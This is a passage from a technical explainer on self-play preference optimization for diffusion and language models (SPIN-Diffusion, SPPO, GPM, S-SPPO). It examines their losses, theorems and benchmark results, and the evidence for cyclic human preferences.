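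loss = ℓ( −β · [ (E_new − E_old) − (E′_new − E′_old) ] ),

where ℓ is the logistic loss from SPIN, and "old" and "new" refer to the previous model and the one in training. The loss falls when the new model predicts steps toward the training image better, or steps toward the generated image worse. For example, suppose that both errors start at 1.0 and β is 10. If E falls to 0.9 and E′ rises to 1.05, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20.

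The exact loss adds up the errors over every step before applying ℓ, which requires storing every intermediate image. Because ℓ is convex, the average of the one-step losses is never lower than the exact loss, so training can minimize that average by sampling one step at a time. Yuan and colleagues also add fresh noise to each finished generated image instead of recording how the model made it. Their theorems carry over SPIN's main results but again do not prove that training reaches the target distribution.

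According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles the probability problem in the same way as SPIN-Diffusion. Its loss has the same form, but the second image is one a person rejected, and the old model is always the original one. So it needs two images and a human choice for each prompt, while SPIN-Diffusion needs only one image.

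### The Pick-a-Pic results

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image pairs in which a person marked the better image. They trained SPIN-Diffusion and the SFT baseline only on the preferred images, so SPIN-Diffusion still benefited from the human comparisons that selected its training data. The images came from two other models, Dreamlike and a test version of the larger SDXL, so part of the improvement may be distillation, as with SPIN.

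The main comparison used four automatic scorers instead of human judges. For each of 500 test prompts, the researchers generated five images and kept the one with the highest average score across the four. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward were trained on human preference data, and the Aesthetic score measures visual appeal.

| Model | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
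| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 0.2699 | 0.816 | 5.77 |
| SFT | 21.45 | 0.2749 | 1.105 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, public version | 21.59 | 0.2724 | 0.963 | 5.86 |
| Diffusion-DPO, trained by Yuan and colleagues | 21.89 | 0.2753 | 1.050 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, iteration 1 | 21.67 | 0.2728 | 1.013 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, iteration 2 | 21.96 | 0.2751 | 1.109 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, iteration 3 | 22.00 | 0.2759 | 1.124 | 6.25 |

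SPIN-Diffusion beat SFT on two of the four scores after one iteration and had the highest value on all four after three. Replacing the opponent mattered here too, since training longer against the first opponent lowered most scores.

By average score, the final SPIN-Diffusion model beat the stronger Diffusion-DPO model on 70.2% of prompts. Its lead was largest on the Aesthetic score, where it won on 86.8% of prompts, compared with 62.4% on PickScore and about 56% on the other two. The Aesthetic score is also the least reliable guide to human preference. On a sample of 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, it agreed with the human choice 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 74.1% for PickScore. The 70.2% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that people would prefer SPIN-Diffusion's images. SPIN-Diffusion also trained for 750 steps in total, compared with 350 for that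 Diffusion-DPO model.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses SPIN-Diffusion as a baseline for a method that keeps the model close to both its previous version and a fixed reference model. SPIN-Diffusion measures change only from the previous version. The paper also includes SEPPO, which builds its preference pairs from images generated by both the current model and an earlier or reference model.

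## From May 2024: SPPO and preferences that a single score cannot express

SPPO replaces SPIN's fixed example responses with a separate preference model, which estimates how likely one response is to beat another. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* to work even when no ranking of the responses fits all the comparisons.

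### Responses that beat each other in a circle

Suppose three people each rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* uses an example like this to show that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do.

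No Bradley-Terry scores can fit this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, when the true figure is 67%. With equal scores, RLHF would leave the model unchanged, even if it always answered A and so lost to C two-thirds of the time. A model that gives each answer a third of the time does better, because it wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent.

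That even mix is the Nash equilibrium policy, or von Neumann winner, a concept that Wu and colleagues take from 2015 work on dueling bandits by Dudík and colleagues. This policy is the solution to a game in which two models each try to write the preferred response:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′).

Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against every opponent.

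If one response beats every other more than half the time, π* always gives that response, even if the others form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, π* mixes responses exactly when no such winner exists. They also study a model in which at least three people rank the responses at random, with higher-utility responses more likely to rank higher. As the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1. If the utilities stay within fixed bounds, the chance of an overall winner approaches 0. But thousands of responses can contain a cycle even when most comparisons follow a ranking, so the result about cycles doesn't show that they are common in practice.

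### From the game to a training loss

SPPO approximates π* with the multiplicative-weights method, which Freund and Schapire analyzed for games in 1999. Each iteration aims for

π_(t+1)(y|x) is proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)),

where P(y beats π_t) is the chance that y beats a response from the current model, and η sets the size of the step. This is the best policy under the RLHF objective J when the reward is that win rate, the reference model is π_t, and β is 1/η. Taking logarithms gives

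log(π_(t+1)(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it exactly is impractical. DPO avoids a similar term by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO keeps a separate equation for each response and replaces log Z with η/2, which gives

loss = ( log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − η · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2) )².

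A response should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, less likely if it wins fewer than half, and keep its current probability if it wins exactly half.

The constant η/2 is the correct value of log Z if every comparison is like a coin flip, because each response then wins about half the time. If the responses have a strict order, their win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and log Z becomes log((e^η − 1)/η). For η = 1 that is 0.54, close to 0.5, but for η = 1000, the value used in the experiments, it is about 993 instead of 500. Wu and colleagues reply that the constant acts like a baseline in reinforcement learning, which reduces noise in the updates and doesn't have to be exact.

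### How SPPO differs from related methods

Other researchers had already dropped the Bradley-Terry assumption. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues in 2023, trains a policy to win comparisons against a fixed reference policy. Nash learning from human feedback, from Munos and colleagues in the same year, treats alignment as a two-player game. Munos and colleagues proved that the final policy converges, not just the average of the policies over training, but their proof covers only a simplified model that stores a separate probability for every response.

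Swamy and colleagues independently developed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in 2024. SPO solves the same game as SPPO and, when each prompt gets a single response, uses the same multiplicative-weights update. They tested it on robotics and game tasks with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. SPPO's main addition is therefore a loss simple enough for fine-tuning language models. *REBEL* (2024), developed at about the same time, also uses a squared loss, but it fits the difference between two responses, which cancels log Z.

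Fitting each response separately changes what the loss penalizes. Let a be the logarithm of the winner's change in probability, divided by η, and let b be the same quantity for the loser. If the winner is certain to win, the losses for one pair are

DPO: −log σ(a − b)

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

| What happens in training | a | b | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
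| Winner becomes likelier, loser rarer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Both become rarer | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |

DPO and IPO depend only on the gap a − b, which is 1 in both rows. SPPO also penalizes the winner's fall in probability, which accounts for half of the 4.5. The other half comes from the loser falling further than its target.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) rewrites SPPO in terms of the gap and argues that DPO and SPPO have the same optimization target. The argument doesn't hold for SPPO's actual loss, which differs between two cases in the table that have the same gap.

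### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 in the SPPO paper assumes that every iteration performs the multiplicative-weights update exactly. It concerns the average policy, which picks one of the T models at random for each response. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the best opponent's win rate against this policy exceeds one half by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T.

The proof uses Freund and Schapire's result that, over many rounds, multiplicative weights does almost as well as the best fixed policy. In self-play, each model plays itself, so it wins exactly half the time. No fixed policy can therefore win much more than half the time against the sequence of models, which is the same as playing against their average. The bound also includes a constant that depends on the starting model's least likely response. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this constant is large.

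The experiments ran three iterations, kept only the last model and set η to 1000, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Exact updates of that size would fail on the cycle above. A model that starts with 50% probability on A and 25% each on B and C would put almost all its probability on C, then on B for two iterations, then on A. Each of these policies loses to some other answer two-thirds of the time.

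The actual training took much smaller steps than the formula requires. If a response is certain to beat the four others in its group, its estimated win rate is 0.9, because the estimate also compares the response with itself and counts that as a tie. The formula then requires the response's probability to be multiplied by e^400, which is impossible unless that probability starts below e^−400. As with SPIN, the low learning rate and short training probably determined how much the model changed.

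### The SPPO experiments

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that could already follow instructions. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, without its responses, and used a third of them in each iteration. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used only the best and worst of the five.

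The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with those of the model being tested. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 |
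| SPPO, iteration 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 |
| SPPO, iteration 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |
| DPO, iteration 2 (its best) | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 |
| DPO, iteration 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| IPO, iteration 1 (its best) | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 |
| IPO, iteration 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
| Snorkel's public DPO model | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO, iteration 3 | 38.77 | 39.85 | 2,066 |

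SPPO improved in every iteration, whereas DPO and IPO peaked early. But Snorkel's DPO model, which also started from Mistral-7B and learned from PairRM's judgments, did better than Wu and colleagues' own DPO runs. SPPO therefore led the best available DPO model by about 2 points with length control and less than 1 point without it.

Other benchmarks showed smaller and less steady gains. Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one iteration, a drop Wu and colleagues could not explain, and ended at 7.59. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 65.74 to 66.75 by iteration 2, then fell to 66.40. DPO and IPO both ended below the starting model. Llama-3-8B's average rose throughout, from 68.37 to 70.29, with more than half the gain coming from TruthfulQA.

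When PairRM was the judge, IPO beat SPPO in the final round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers, which fits the lengths in the table. But PairRM's preferences also defined the game that SPPO was supposed to solve, so SPPO's advantage when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge may come from changing the model less rather than from solving the game better.

### Human judgment through PairRM

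Wu and colleagues emphasize that SPPO needed no responses or preferences from GPT-4 or another stronger model. It also needed no new human labels, but it relied on PairRM, which had been trained on earlier judgments. Hugging Face's page *PairRM* (2023) lists six training datasets. Four contain human preferences between summaries, web-based answers, assistant dialogues or chatbot conversations. Another is synthetic, and the sixth is UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore influenced SPPO's training indirectly, through PairRM.

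PairRM takes two responses together as input, so it can represent cyclic preferences. However, comparing every pair among K responses takes about K² runs, and the result for a pair can change when the two responses swap places.

### A preference model that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a paper with Gu as senior author, developed a cheaper alternative called the general preference model (GPM). It reads each response once and describes it by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, (p_i, q_i), and the score for i against j is

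s(i, j) = p_i · q_j − q_i · p_j, with P(i beats j) = σ(s(i, j)).

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. If every q is 1, the score becomes p_i − p_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the embeddings of A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, they represent a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

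Larger versions add up several such scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough dimensions, they can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. For 100 responses, GPM runs the language model 100 times, while comparing every pair directly takes 4,950 runs.

Zhang and colleagues first tested GPM on artificial cycles. They built these from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by choosing three responses where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each on a different quality. GPM predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. This confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but not that people's overall preferences contain them.

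GPM also did better on RewardBench, which mostly compares one good response with one bad one, so cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gains. Accuracy rose from 74.85% to 82.29% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures are for the embedding size that scored best on the test.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that the two-number version failed to learn a cycle of three responses when a fourth response beat all of them. It failed because a cycle requires the three embeddings to surround the center of the circle, but a response can only beat embeddings that lie on one side of its own. The paper's own model, which separates the ranking from the cycles, learned both and was more accurate than GPM.

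### Training with the general preference model

Zhang and colleagues then used GPM to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and with a variant called General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces the win rate with the average score s. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates (%) after three iterations.

| Size of preference model | Training method | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM |
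|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 |
| 2B | GPO | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 |
| 8B | SPPO | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 |
| 8B | GPO | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 |

The paper highlights the raw win rates, where GPM was ahead in every row, but with length control it was behind in all of them. Models trained with GPM also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 characters compared with 1,969, so length probably explains much of the raw advantage.

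These results also suggest that SPPO can succeed without representing cyclic preferences, since it worked well with Bradley-Terry scores, which cannot represent them.

### S-SPPO and the overconfident judge

SPPO treats the preference model's win rates as exact targets, so errors in those rates go straight into training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gave extreme probabilities even when two responses meant almost the same thing. Their method uses a small text-embedding model to measure the similarity S between the responses, then moves the estimated win rate P toward one half:

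new target = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2).

For example, if S is 0.9, a win rate of 0.90 becomes 0.54. A second term in the loss pushes apart the language model's internal representations of the two responses.

S-SPPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate to 40.95%, compared with 38.77% for SPPO. Under a newer version of the judge, the figures were 47.46% and 44.79%. Correcting the targets alone gave 46.16% and adding the second term alone gave 45.20%, so the correction accounted for more of the improvement.

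Chen and colleagues also tested the public SPPO models, a partial replication. The large gain on AlpacaEval held up under the newer judge, with Llama-3-8B rising from 28.31% to 44.79%. Scores on other benchmarks fell from the first SPPO iteration to the third. Llama-3-8B went from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench and from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. The 1.2-point drop on Arena-Hard is too small to justify Chen and colleagues' description of it as a severe collapse. S-SPPO ended at 8.22 on MT-Bench and 31.5 on Arena-Hard.

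The correction has a drawback in math and programming, where two nearly identical answers can differ in a single decisive symbol. Chen and colleagues point out that in such cases S-SPPO would weaken the training signal but not reverse it. On GSM8K, S-SPPO scored slightly higher than SPPO with both starting models.

### How common cycles are

Studies of individuals find few cycles. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs. On average, 4% of their triads were inconsistent, and about 60% of the students had no inconsistencies. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise describes violations as relatively scarce. Neither result rules out cycles in groups, which can arise even when every member is consistent.

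Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, offer some evidence about group preferences. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyzed 33,000 of the site's conversations, involving 20 models. Its rankings mostly agreed with the site's single-score ratings, although one method found some cycles. These were among chatbots across many prompts, not among answers to the same prompt.

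AI judges are often inconsistent too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B violated transitivity in 10.8% of cases. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer violations from GPT-4o than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that some cycles are mistakes. Others may arise from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation for cycles in language models' own choices.

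This distinction matters for training because a model should learn real disagreements but not a judge's errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, corrects cyclic labels or gives them less weight when they conflict with a model checked against human judgments. SPPO instead uses the preference model's outputs without correcting them. Deciding which approach is better would require many people to compare the same three or more answers to each prompt, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* notes the lack of a curated dataset of cyclic human preferences.
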